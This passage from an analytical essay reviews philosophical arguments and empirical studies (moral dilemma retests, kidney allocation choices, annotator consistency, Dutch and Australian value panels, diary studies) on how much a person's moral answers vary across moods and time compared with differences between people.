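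Carlsmith concludes that choosing a process of reflection is partly a decision about what to value, and that no fact about oneself can settle that decision. He still expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if those versions disagreed about much else. He also allows that very different processes might turn out to agree. His argument shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how often the processes would disagree or how seriously.

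### A computer model of reflection

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a simulation to count how many different conclusions the same method produces. Each case in their model is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. For a question like Joan's, the features might include whether the person in need is a child and whether anyone else could help.

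A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features on which another case can differ from it and still fall under the principle. If cases have four yes-or-no features and the tolerance is one quarter, a principle centred on yes-yes-yes-yes covers that case and the four cases that differ from it in one feature. With five features, there are 128 principles that accept some cases and reject others. Two agents who each picked one of these at random would choose the same one less than 1% of the time.

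Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. The agent takes the cases one at a time and follows its rule unless the rule conflicts with an intuition. It can then respond in one of four ways:

- change the rule's central case
- change the rule's tolerance
- drop the intuition and follow the rule
- postpone the case, and follow the rule if the case comes up again.

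The agent never reopens a case it has accepted or rejected, and any new rule must fit its earlier verdicts. These restrictions ensure that every agent eventually reaches an equilibrium in which its rule correctly sorts all the cases.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents that did not communicate, and counted the different equilibria in each group. They varied the agents' starting tolerance, the proportion of cases the agents had intuitions about, and how the agents usually handled conflicts. In some runs, the agents shared a starting rule, an order of cases or a ranking of which features mattered most. In some runs, the agents' intuitions favored accepting a case only if it had one key feature.

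When the ten agents had little in common, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Sharing a starting rule greatly reduced divergence. Averaged over the other settings, groups with different starting rules diverged more in their best case than groups with the same rule did in their worst. More intuitions led to more divergence, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave the agents another chance to choose differently. Agents that mostly adjusted their tolerance had fewer options, so they diverged less than agents that mostly changed their central case.

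Other kinds of support helped less. Agreement about which features mattered most had only a small effect, and a key feature helped only when the agents had intuitions about at most about a tenth of the cases. The agents agreed most when they shared a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of features, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about, and the order of cases. Even then they did not always agree, because small random differences in how they responded to a conflict could lead them to different views.

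One can also think of the ten agents as ten attempts by Joan to reach a reflective view, each beginning in a different mood. A mood might change her intuitions, the order in which cases occur to her, or her willingness to give up a principle. If it didn't change her starting principle, the ten Joans would resemble the agents with a shared starting rule. They would probably reach several conclusions, but fewer than ten people who started from different principles. If grief and fear gave the Joans different starting principles, they would no longer reach fewer conclusions than those ten people.

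The model contains no moods, so it cannot show which of these is more realistic. Counting equilibria also treats a difference between 10% and 11% the same as a difference between 1% and 25%. Baumgaertner and Lassiter compared the final rules and found that most groups' rules did not substantially overlap, so the disagreements were not just small differences. But a difference of two features out of five cannot be converted into percentage points of Joan's income.

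The model may also exaggerate how much early accidents matter. Its designers argue that their simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach, so real people should find it harder to agree. The simplifications do seem to make it easier for each agent to reach some equilibrium, but the ban on reopening cases could make it harder for agents to reach the same one, because every early choice is permanent. Joan can reconsider in June what she decided in November. She can also reread what she wrote then, which is a little like talking to another agent. The designers suspect that agents who shared their verdicts would converge much more quickly.

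### What a mood can teach

If Joan says in November that grief has let her see properly, the theories above partly support her. Brandt wanted people to confront the facts vividly, and Rosati argued that an adviser without empathy could not understand how a person hurts others. If it takes some sorrow to appreciate what a death means, a theory cannot consistently require both full appreciation and freedom from distress. Compassion can likewise make someone else's suffering hard to ignore, and awe can make a person's own worries seem small.

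However, vividness strengthens whatever desire it serves. In February, Joan vividly imagines the bank taking her house. If grief taught her something about death, fear may have taught her something about insecurity that she had never fully understood. The first lesson supports 25% and the second 1%. Compassion can also draw her attention to one person she can see and away from many she can't. A mood may help Joan understand why something matters without helping her judge how much it matters compared with everything else.

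Grief both informs Joan and disturbs her judgment, so it is more useful to separate these two effects than to trust or distrust the whole mood. Once her grief had eased, she could recall in detail what she understood in November and answer again. If she then said 15% and kept to it, the extra five points would seem to come from something she had learned.

The ten points that disappeared would be harder to interpret. They may have come from exhaustion and shock. But if Sobel is right that remembering an experience differs from having it, Joan, once calm, may no longer be able to appreciate what she knew in grief. It would help to try the reverse too, and ask Joan to go through her reasons from June while she was still grieving. If she arrived at about 15% in both moods, she would not need to decide which mood to trust. If she still said 25% in grief and 10% when calm, she would have to decide,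 and on Carlsmith's account no further fact about her would determine the answer.

Like Marcello's objection, these arguments show that such a split is possible, but not how wide it would be. Sobel's objection would be just as sound whether Joan's ideal advisers differed by half a percentage point or by 24. These arguments also apply to everyone. If the order in which Joan learns the facts can change her conclusions, it can also lead her and Martin to disagree, so reasons to expect disagreement within a person are often reasons to expect more disagreement between people. To find out whether people disagree more with themselves or with each other, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions more than once.

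## Studies that ask people the same question more than once

Several research teams have asked the same people the same moral questions on different days. Most of the questions concerned life and death, the sessions were usually days rather than months apart, and participants typically answered within seconds. The results provide little direct evidence about reflective preferences, but they give a first estimate of how much one person's answers vary compared with how much answers differ between people.

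### Dilemmas a week apart

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports a study in which 288 people, nearly all of them British, rated six moral dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier account of the same project, prints the dilemmas in full. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can push a switch that sends it into a smaller room with one worker. In another, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use that patient's organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person in each dilemma should act, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not). The characters had new names the second time, so that fewer participants would recognise the dilemmas.

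On an average dilemma, 49% of participants gave a different rating the second time. Many of these changes were small, but 14% of participants crossed the midpoint, switching between saying that the person should act and saying that the person should not. Those who crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. The share who crossed ranged from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas leak. Only 5% of participants repeated all six ratings exactly, though 46% did not cross the midpoint on any dilemma.

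The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. This roughly estimates the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, which ignores shifts shared by everyone. So about two-thirds of the variance in ratings of a given dilemma came from differences between people that lasted at least a week. On that estimate, the expected squared difference between one person's two ratings is about a third of that between the ratings of two random people.

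If people had changed their minds for good reasons, one would expect their new answers to last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked again after another week and got usable answers from 241 of the participants. The odds of reversing on a dilemma in the second interval were about five times as high for people who had reversed on it in the first as for those who hadn't. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as a sign that the changes did not generally last.

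That seems a little too strong. Only 12% of ratings reversed in the second interval, and a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that perhaps a third of the earlier reversers, or slightly more, reversed again. The rest stayed on their new side or moved to the midpoint. People who picked a side at random each week would cross back half the time, so the group probably includes some who wavered and some who had settled on a new answer.

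Nearly half of the participants had thought about a dilemma or discussed one outside the study, but only 16% said that this had changed their mind, and those participants accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Questionnaires about open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are often wrong about why they changed their minds, but nothing in these results suggests that most of the changes came from careful thought.

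Longer gaps don't seem to produce many more reversals. Rehren reanalysed a public dataset in which 127 people rated moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the moral theme, 10–15% of ratings crossed the midpoint over one year and 13–20% over two and a half years. These statements differ from dilemmas about killing, so the comparison is loose. Still, if people's views mainly changed by gradual drift, two and a half years should have produced far more reversals than one week did. Much of the change apparently happens within days and then stops accumulating.

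### Why averages hold steadier than single answers

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017) reports more reassuring results on how willing people are to approve of harming one person for a greater overall benefit. In the first study, 122 adults answered in two sessions. Two larger groups, of 130 and 327 adults, each made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect such answers. People largely kept their position relative to one another, and their combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

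The first of these studies asked for yes-or-no answers to the same five dilemmas in sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers correlated at 0.66 between sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong present their own 0.66 as a replication, but theirs is the typical correlation for a single dilemma, while the earlier figure is for an average of five. The earlier figure may be no higher, despite the averaging, because a yes or no carries less information than a rating from 1 to 7.

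Averages are usually steadier than single answers because unrelated variation in the answers partly cancels out. Suppose that people's general willingness to sacrifice one person for many has a variance of 1, and that each answer adds unrelated variation with a variance of 2. Two single answers from the same person then correlate at 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Averaging divides the unrelated variance by the number of answers, so two averages of eight answers correlate at 1/(1 + 2/8), or 0.80, and two averages of 32 answers at 1/(1 + 2/32), or 0.94, even though the single answers are as changeable as before.

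So both results can be true of the same people. Someone's average answer over many dilemmas is a good guide to their general leaning, but it can still be poor at predicting what they would say tomorrow about one patient.

The arithmetic assumes that answers vary independently. A random error on the gas leak question is then unrelated to one on the surgeon question, so the two tend to cancel when averaged. But a mood that lasts a whole session could shift every answer in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that shift. If such shifts were large and differed between people, averages from two sessions would correlate poorly. The correlation of 0.66 between sessions limits how large the shifts could have been but does not rule them out.

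Helzer and colleagues established that people's order relative to one another stays the same. This matters for describing individuals, but it doesn't settle how far a whole population's answers might move, because a mood effect common to everyone would leave that order unchanged.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Researchers who want AI systems to reflect people's moral views often ask volunteers to choose between pairs of options, then fit a model to the choices. They usually ask each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough by asking people more than once which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney.

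Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. The first study had 30 participants and described patients by the decades of life they would gain, dependent children, past drinking and serious crimes. The second had 82 participants and used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to spot.

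The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs in each study to be easy and three to be controversial. They measured stability as the share of answers in which a person chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten would be 80% stable, and nobody can score below 50%.

Average stability was about 99% on the easy pairs. On the controversial pairs, the average share of minority answers was around 10–18%, according to the paper's summary. For the four pairs on which participants actually disagreed substantially, the averages ranged from 10.3% to 14.2%. Only five of the 52 people analysed in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs.

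These figures may overstate how consistently the general public would answer. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only people who gave at least 300 of the 600 requested answers, which left 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second. People who keep answering a repetitive survey are probably more careful than those who drop out.

### A worked comparison

In one controversial pair, labelled S2C2, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years and could work 20 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years and could work 40 hours a week. A is underweight and B is obese. A received 52.9% of the answers and B 47.1%, but the average person was 86.4% stable, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

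The formula for yes-or-no questions gives a 49.8% chance (2 × 0.529 × 0.471) that two random people disagree. Two answers from the same person differ with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is that person's stability. This would be 23.5% if everyone were exactly 86.4% stable, but stability ranges from 50% to 100%, and this spread lowers the average chance that the two answers differ. If stability has a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *d*, that average is 2(*m* − *m*² − *d*²), which comes to 19.4%.

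The disagreement rates in the table were calculated from the splits, averages and standard deviations published by Boerstler and colleagues, who did not report the rates themselves. In the last column, the lower figure uses the reported spread, and the higher figure assumes everyone was equally stable.

| Pair | Split of answers | Mean stability (standard deviation) | Two random people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves |
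|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C1 | 63.2 to 36.8 | 85.8% (14.1) | 46.5% | 20.4–24.4% |
| S2C2 | 52.9 to 47.1 | 86.4% (14.4) | 49.8% | 19.4–23.5% |
| S2C3 | 71.9 to 28.1 | 87.9% (14.5) | 40.4% | 17.1–21.3% |
| S2U1 (easy) | 99.2 to 0.8 | 99.0% (3.8) | 1.6% | 1.7–2.0% |

The lower figures are slightly too low because the formula in effect allows an answer to be compared with itself. Participants saw each pair roughly 10 to 20 times, so correcting for this raises the rate for S2C2 to between 20% and 22%. After the correction, two random people disagree a little more than twice as often as one person disagrees with themselves on each of the three controversial pairs.

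The first rate could not have been lower than the second, so only the size of the gap is informative. It implies that lasting differences between people explain about 50–60% of the variation on these pairs, somewhat less than the two-thirds for ratings of dilemmas. These results don't clearly support even the weaker version of the conjecture, that answers vary more within people than people's averages vary from each other.

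The easy pair illustrates the earlier warning about consensus. The intraclass correlation is about zero because the two rates are practically equal (the figure for one person is slightly higher only because of rounding). But nearly everyone chose the same patient, and the few exceptions look like slips.

Some people's answers also vary much more than others', which an average doesn't show. On S2C2, about 15 participants always chose the same patient, while four chose each patient roughly half the time. On this question, those four disagreed with themselves about as often as two strangers disagree with each other, so asking a different person would have added hardly any uncertainty beyond that of asking on a different day.

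### From single answers to a person's whole pattern

The repeated pairs make up only a tenth of the questions in the first study and a fifth in the second. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then used the models to predict choices between every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions from two sessions of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for two different people. The researchers call the small gap surprising, since one might expect people to agree with themselves much more than with others.

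The comparison is uneven because each session's model learned from about 60 answers, while each model used to compare different people learned from all of one person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Models fitted to less data pick up more chance patterns, which reduce their agreement with other models. The researchers also generated answers from a fixed rule, such as always favouring whoever has waited longer and using the other features only to break ties. Models fitted to separate sessions of those answers still agreed only 88.6% of the time.

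More than half of the apparent 20-point disagreement within people could therefore arise without anyone changing their mind. Models of different people would probably have agreed on fewer than 73.4% of pairs if each had been trained on a single session. A fair comparison would show a gap wider than six points, though it isn't clear how much wider.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions out of a possible five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Patients now had eight features, including the chance that their body would reject the kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four favoured each patient.

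Participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the features conflicted. For a pair with a 20% average, two answers from the same person would differ 32% of the time if everyone had that same rate. The true figure would be lower because people vary in how consistent they are.

A person's fitted models also agreed less when more time separated the two sessions, even after correcting for chance agreement, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12). To look for different kinds of change, Keswani and colleagues split participants into a more stable and a less stable half in two ways, once by their answers to the repeated pairs and once by their fitted models.

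| Number of people | Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | How their models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Steadier | Steadier | Relied more and more on the most important feature |
| 49 | Steadier | Less steady | The same, from a more complicated starting point |
| 55 | Less steady | Steadier | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| 153 | Less steady | Less steady | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

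The changes in the top two rows are the most interesting for the study of reflective preferences. Someone who weighs eight features on Monday and mainly two by the following week may have worked out what matters to them, or may have got bored. Keswani and colleagues raise both possibilities and say that people's choices alone can't show which is right, because the data don't include their reasons.

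The other two rows call for more caution. Splitting at the median puts about half of the participants in the less steady group, however steady everyone is. The measure of changing weights adds up squared changes from session to session, so it can only grow, and random answers would also make it grow. The 153 people in the last row may have been revising their values or answering somewhat haphazardly. They did spend less time on each pair than the 55 people in the row above.

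Giving steady answers didn't guarantee that people knew what had influenced them, either. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their answers. Among those with steadier answers, the ratings matched the fitted models slightly less well, apparently because these people relied on a few features but reported using more.

Keswani and colleagues found that the choices of less steady people were harder to predict. They trained a small neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers not used in training. The error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least steady people than for the 147 steadiest. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, though that model made more errors than the individual networks did for every group. Among the least steady people,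 the individual networks also tended to be less accurate the further ahead they predicted.

Part of that result is unavoidable. If someone randomly departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual choice will be wrong 20% of the time. A high error rate therefore isn't evidence that a person's values changed. An error rate that rises over time is better evidence, because purely random departures would be equally hard to predict in every later session.

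### Annotators and simulated people

People are also inconsistent when they label data for training AI. Developers routinely check whether annotators agree with one another, but much less often check whether an annotator would give the same label again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) found that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

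A figure like that changes how we should interpret disagreement between annotators. Suppose that two annotators give different yes-or-no labels 30% of the time, and that each contradicts their own earlier label 25% of the time. Lasting differences between the annotators would then explain only the remaining five points, or a sixth of the variation. A developer who saw only the 30% might easily attribute all of it to differences in values.

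Studies that use language models to simulate particular people have made people's agreement with their own earlier answers a standard benchmark. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a model answer surveys as each of them would. The participants answered the same surveys twice, two weeks apart. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, people matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, and the simulations matched them 69% of the time. The paper's headline result of 85% is the simulations' rate divided by the participants' own.

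Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) included a similar baseline in *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans who answered about 500 questions over four rounds. The last round repeated earlier tasks, and people gave the same answers about 82% of the time. The questions covered a broad range of topics, many unrelated to morality, yet people changed their answers about as often as participants did on the controversial kidney pairs.

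A simulation can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other, so a person's agreement with themselves isn't a true ceiling on a simulation's accuracy. If someone says yes on 80% of occasions, two of their answers match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always said yes would match them 80% of the time. It does better by leaving out the variation, which is fine if the variation is error. But if the person sincerely holds a different view one day in five, the simulation gets a higher score for ignoring that view.

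### What makes an answer change

Haste does not explain the kidney results well. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On S2C2, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on the others. They also had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Slips of the finger must therefore have been rare, although someone who isn't paying attention can easily confirm a careless choice.

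How closely matched the two patients were for a participant explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score both patients. On controversial pairs, people were less stable when the two scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the difference in scores and stability. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern. Some of these participants may have been indifferent, and could have alternated between the patients while consistently believing that neither had the better claim.

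In *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, Koriat (2012) proposes that people's answers change on close calls because a question brings to mind only a small sample of the considerations they have stored about it. Someone asked where to shop for groceries might remember that the market is hot, or that the supermarket sells something the market doesn't. They choose whichever option most of the sample favours, and next week a different sample may favour the other, even though the stored considerations are the same.

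To test this, Koriat asked 41 students 60 everyday questions, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat. They answered each question five times, spread over two days a week apart. When a student chose one option four times and the other once, their confidence averaged 69 out of 100 for the usual choice and 41 for the exception. This fits the idea that people make the exceptional choice when the considerations they sample are more mixed. Students repeated their first choice 97% of the time, although only 70% of them shared the majority preference on the average question. Their answers were more consistent than those the other studies' participants gave about kidneys, but the students answered several times on the same day and may have remembered their earlier answers.

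If this account is right, more thought should make answers steadier. Suppose that 70% of someone's considerations favour patient A. They would choose A 70% of the time if they went by one consideration, 87% if they went by the majority of seven, and 97% if they went by the majority of 21. Much of the self-disagreement in these studies might then disappear on reflection, because it came from stopping early.

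That hopeful conclusion depends on people drawing a fair sample of considerations. If grief makes considerations about death come to mind more easily, a grieving person who thinks longer will collect more of them and become surer of the answer they support. Longer thought would then remove the chance variation within each mood but leave the difference between moods in place, or even increase it.

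None of these studies recorded people's moods, so we can't tell from them which of these happens. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that tiredness, alcohol or passing emotions may have affected some of their participants' answers, and recommend that future studies record such influences. Without that information, nobody can test the version of the conjecture that could still be true, which is that two people in the same mood agree with each other more than one person agrees with themselves across moods.

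Existing data from the kidney studies could narrow this down a little. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues and the one by Keswani and colleagues, participants saw the repeated pairs twice in each session, but the stability scores combine those repeats with the ones on different days. If people contradict themselves as often within half an hour as across several days, the mood of the day can't have much effect. If they contradict themselves far less within a session, something that lasts longer than a slip is changing their answers.

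Even when researchers record moods, two weeks is a short time to observe a person in very different moods. Most participants were presumably living through fairly ordinary days, so these figures probably understate how much their answers would change over a year.

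## Diaries and surveys that follow people's values over time

Over several years, most people go through something hard, such as losing a job or a parent, having a child, or falling ill. Surveys repeated with the same people year after year therefore cover a wider range of circumstances than the dilemma and kidney studies did. People fill in diaries every day or several times a day, so diaries are better at catching moods that pass within hours. Both usually cover values and behaviour in general terms, so they are a better guide to what Joan cares about than to how much of her income she would give away.

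### Eleven years of values in the Netherlands

In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) analysed a panel recruited at random from the Dutch population register. Between 2008 and 2019, 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 gave 34,129 sets of answers, about three each. They rated how important 34 goals and qualities were as guiding principles in their lives, from 1 (extremely unimportant) to 7 (extremely important).

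Some people rate every value as important, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating for that year from each rating the person gave. Someone who gives equality a 6 when their average is 5 scores +1. The scores measure how much a value matters to a person compared with that person's other values. The researchers then combined some of the items into seven broader values. For each of these, they calculated an intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from stable differences between people.

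| Value | What people rated | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | A comfortable life | 0.45 |
| Benevolence | Sincere and truthful, helpful, loving, open | 0.49 |
| Stimulation | A world of beauty, an exciting life | 0.51 |
| Achievement | A sense of accomplishment, social recognition, intellectual | 0.52 |
| Universalism | A world at peace, freedom, equality | 0.53 |
| Self-direction | Creative, wisdom | 0.54 |
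| Conformity | Proper, polite, obedient | 0.59 |

About half of the variation is therefore within people. One person's scores in two different years typically differ by about 64–74% as much as two random people's scores do. One might expect a smaller difference for what people call their guiding principles.

Hedonism and benevolence appear to vary more within people than between them. Smallenbroek and Stanciu take hedonism's low correlation as a sign that it changes most within individuals. But hedonism was measured with a single item, so there are no other answers to average out a careless one. If error made up 18% of its within-person variance, the correlation without error would be one half, and hedonism would vary as much between people as within them. The phone survey that repeated emotion questions within seconds found a larger share of error, 27%.

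The benevolence score is an average of four items, so error is a less obvious explanation for its low correlation, although 6% error would be enough to raise the correlation to one half. People also ranked benevolence among their highest values, so the low correlation may partly reflect wide agreement about its importance.

Slow change explains little of the within-person half. The model gave each person their own straight-line trend, and these trends accounted for only 1–2% of the variance. Universalism changed fastest on average, rising by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or less than 0.25 over the whole period. However, a straight line fits sudden changes badly, so some people may have changed permanently after a divorce or a birth without showing much of a trend.

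Shorter studies of values, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu review, can be used to divide up the rest, though only roughly because the studies used different samples. People's scores correlated at about 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Taken at face value, these correlations imply that about a quarter of the variance consists of error and changes that happen within weeks, while another fifth appears only over longer periods. Slips and passing moods would belong to the first portion. The second could include the effects of a hard winter or a long illness, as well as lasting changes of mind.

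The Dutch data also offer rare evidence of a circumstance moving many people's values in the same direction. People rated all the values as less important when unemployment was higher and more important when the economy grew faster. Relative to other values, universalism mattered less when unemployment was high, while benevolence and achievement mattered more in times of growth. These relative shifts were small, since the economy, age, gender, generation and time together explained at most 6% of the variance in relative scores.

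Subtracting each person's average removes anything that raises or lowers all their ratings together. This sensibly corrects for a habit of choosing high numbers, but a low mood can make everything seem less worthwhile, and the subtraction would remove most of that effect too. The panel's relative scores can therefore show whether hard times change which values come first, but not whether people care less about all of them.

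### The values people rank highest

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, looked at whether people's most important values are also their steadiest. In 2017 and 2019, 2,875 Australian adults picked the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five. This forced them to choose even when they might have rated all five highly.

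Across 20 values, the average correlation over the two years was 0.55, close to the earlier figure for similar intervals. Lake and colleagues used quantile correlations to see whether stability depended on importance. A quantile correlation uses everyone's data, as an ordinary correlation does, but describes how two sets of scores are related around a chosen point, such as the 80th percentile, rather than on average. For the value of having power through resources, the ordinary correlation was 0.57, while the quantile correlation was 0.92 at the 80th percentile of importance and 0.25 at the 20th.

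Most of the other values followed the same pattern. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act on their most important values in many situations, and that each act strengthens the value. People act on less important values less often, and these values may fluctuate with life conditions or with how a person feels at the time.

The scoring may have produced part of this pattern. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, and a value scored 1 if someone picked it as most important exactly as often as least important. The range above 1 was therefore four times as wide as the range below it. Quantile correlations come from the slopes of fitted lines, and stretching the top of a scale makes those slopes steeper there, even if people's choices are equally steady throughout. The scoring is probably not the whole explanation, because Lake and colleagues found related patterns with ordinary rating scales in the same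 sample.

If the pattern is real, much of the instability in a person's answers would concern things they don't care about very much. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a reflective preference beneath the changing answers. But the fact that someone considers a value important doesn't show that they have reflected on it. Bob, in Yudkowsky's example, could have ranked the values of his religious upbringing first for decades without ever examining them.

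Hard choices also tend to set important values against each other. Joan could rank helping people in need and keeping her family secure highest in June, November and February and still give her three different answers, because a ranking doesn't settle how much of one value she would trade for another. The exceptions in the Australian data included personal and societal security and the two benevolence values, caring and dependability, none of which became clearly steadier as it became more important.

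### Acting on a value and holding it

Diary studies find much more variation than the yearly surveys do, but mostly in behaviour. Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* reports three studies in which people repeatedly described their current behaviour over two to three weeks of everyday life. The descriptions covered the five broad traits psychologists commonly use, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, so one person's behaviour over a fortnight varied across much of the range found between different people, though each person's average for each trait was almost perfectly stable.

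As with the moral dilemmas, much of the variation cancels out in the averages, so people can be highly predictable over a month even when they are hard to predict at a particular moment.

Some of this variation follows changes in people's surroundings. Lindner, Stieger and colleagues (2023), in *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, questioned 962 people four times a day for six days. Variety in people's company, location and activities was associated with changes in how they expressed some traits but not others. A person can be talkative at a party and quiet at a funeral without changing their mind about the value of conversation.

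Wagner and Gander (2024), in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well-being*, studied traits closer to moral values. Every day for two weeks, 199 German-speaking adults, three-quarters of them students, rated how often they had shown each of 24 strengths, such as kindness, fairness and bravery. They had already completed a longer questionnaire about their character. For 18 of the strengths, participants' average daily ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with their questionnaire scores.

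The six strengths with weaker correlations were bravery, teamwork, fairness, leadership, forgiveness and self-regulation. Experts had previously judged all of these except fairness to be among the strengths that depend most on the occasion. People can be kind on almost any day, but they can forgive only when someone has wronged them, so a person who forgives nobody in a fortnight may just have had nothing to forgive. Leadership and teamwork accordingly varied more from day to day than the average strength, while honesty and kindness varied less.

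People felt better than usual on days when they were more curious, hopeful or kind than they usually were. Prudence was the main exception, since people felt slightly worse on days when they were more prudent. Wagner and Gander note that careful people may miss out on pleasant experiences, or that bad events may make people more careful. The diary can't show whether mood or behaviour changes first. If Joan did less for other people on anxious days, anxiety might have changed what she valued, or she might have been too tired to act on values that hadn't changed.

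Steady behaviour isn't a reliable sign of firm principles either. In one study, people who scored higher on questionnaires for honesty and fairness varied slightly more from day to day in the strengths they showed. They may have been responding to what each situation required, but the effects were small and the study did not record the situations.

A better diary asks about the value itself, as the one in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* did. Participants received seven prompts a day for a week. At each prompt, they reported what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, whether they had chosen to do it, and how important each of nine values had been to them during the activity.

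The question about choice separates what people want from what their boss or their children require of them. But how much a value matters during an activity differs from how much it matters in a person's life. Joan might truthfully answer that helping strangers played no part in the 15 minutes she spent marking homework. To find out whether she held the value less strongly at that moment, researchers would have to ask how much she cared about helping strangers in general.

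### Changeable people or changeable ratings

Fleeson also found that some people's behaviour consistently varies more than others'. But the same result would appear if some people habitually used more of the rating scale than others.

Earlier experiments by Baird and colleagues, which Anvari and colleagues review, gave some support to this criticism. Baird's team had people rate their own personality and feelings repeatedly, and also rate characters from *The Simpsons* and their satisfaction with 25 neutral things, such as their telephone number. People whose ratings of themselves varied more also gave more varied ratings of the unrelated things, as you would expect if they just tended to use more of the scale.

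However, these studies had only 93 to 203 participants, and someone whose moods vary may really be more satisfied with some neutral things than with others. Anvari and colleagues therefore used images that differed in blurriness, colour or shade of grey, since an unstable personality seems unlikely to make a grey square look darker. The largest of their ten correlations was 0.13, and removing the variability in image ratings barely changed their other results. Response style probably adds a little to some people's apparent changeability but can't explain most of it.

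The same study found that people are poor judges of how changeable they are. Their answers to questionnaires about their own changeability correlated at only 0.14 to 0.30 with how much their feelings, personality or self-esteem actually varied from one rating to the next. If this holds for values too, asking Joan whether her views depend on her mood would be a poor substitute for asking her about those views when she is in different moods.

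The way people use a rating scale can also inflate the differences between them, as when Martin scores low only because he avoids high numbers. The Dutch researchers' subtraction corrects for a general preference for high or low numbers but not for a preference for extreme ratings over moderate ones, so their intraclass correlations may still be somewhat too high.

### Whether people return to their old answers

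*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of whether a change in someone's survey answers lasts. In the first, experience moves people to a new position, and they stay there until something else moves them. In the second, each person has a settled baseline, and the effect of anything that pushes them away from it wears off by the next survey.

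Three surveys are enough to distinguish lasting changes from temporary departures from a baseline. Suppose people answer in 2008, 2010 and 2012. If changes last, the 2010 answer is the best predictor of the 2012 answer, and the 2008 answer adds nothing. If people return to a baseline, the two earlier answers are equally useful, and the best prediction is based on their average. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight the more recent answer deserved. A weight of one half shows no sign of lasting change, and weights closer to 1 are stronger evidence of it.

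They applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, using panels that answered three times between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, the weight was between 0.5 and 0.6. The settled-baseline account fitted best for 75 questions, including many about abortion, civil liberties, race and gender.

One question was whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If everyone had a fixed baseline, about half of these people would repeat their second answer in the third survey, because one yes and one no don't show which answer a person usually gives. In fact, 147 did, about 18 more than expected.

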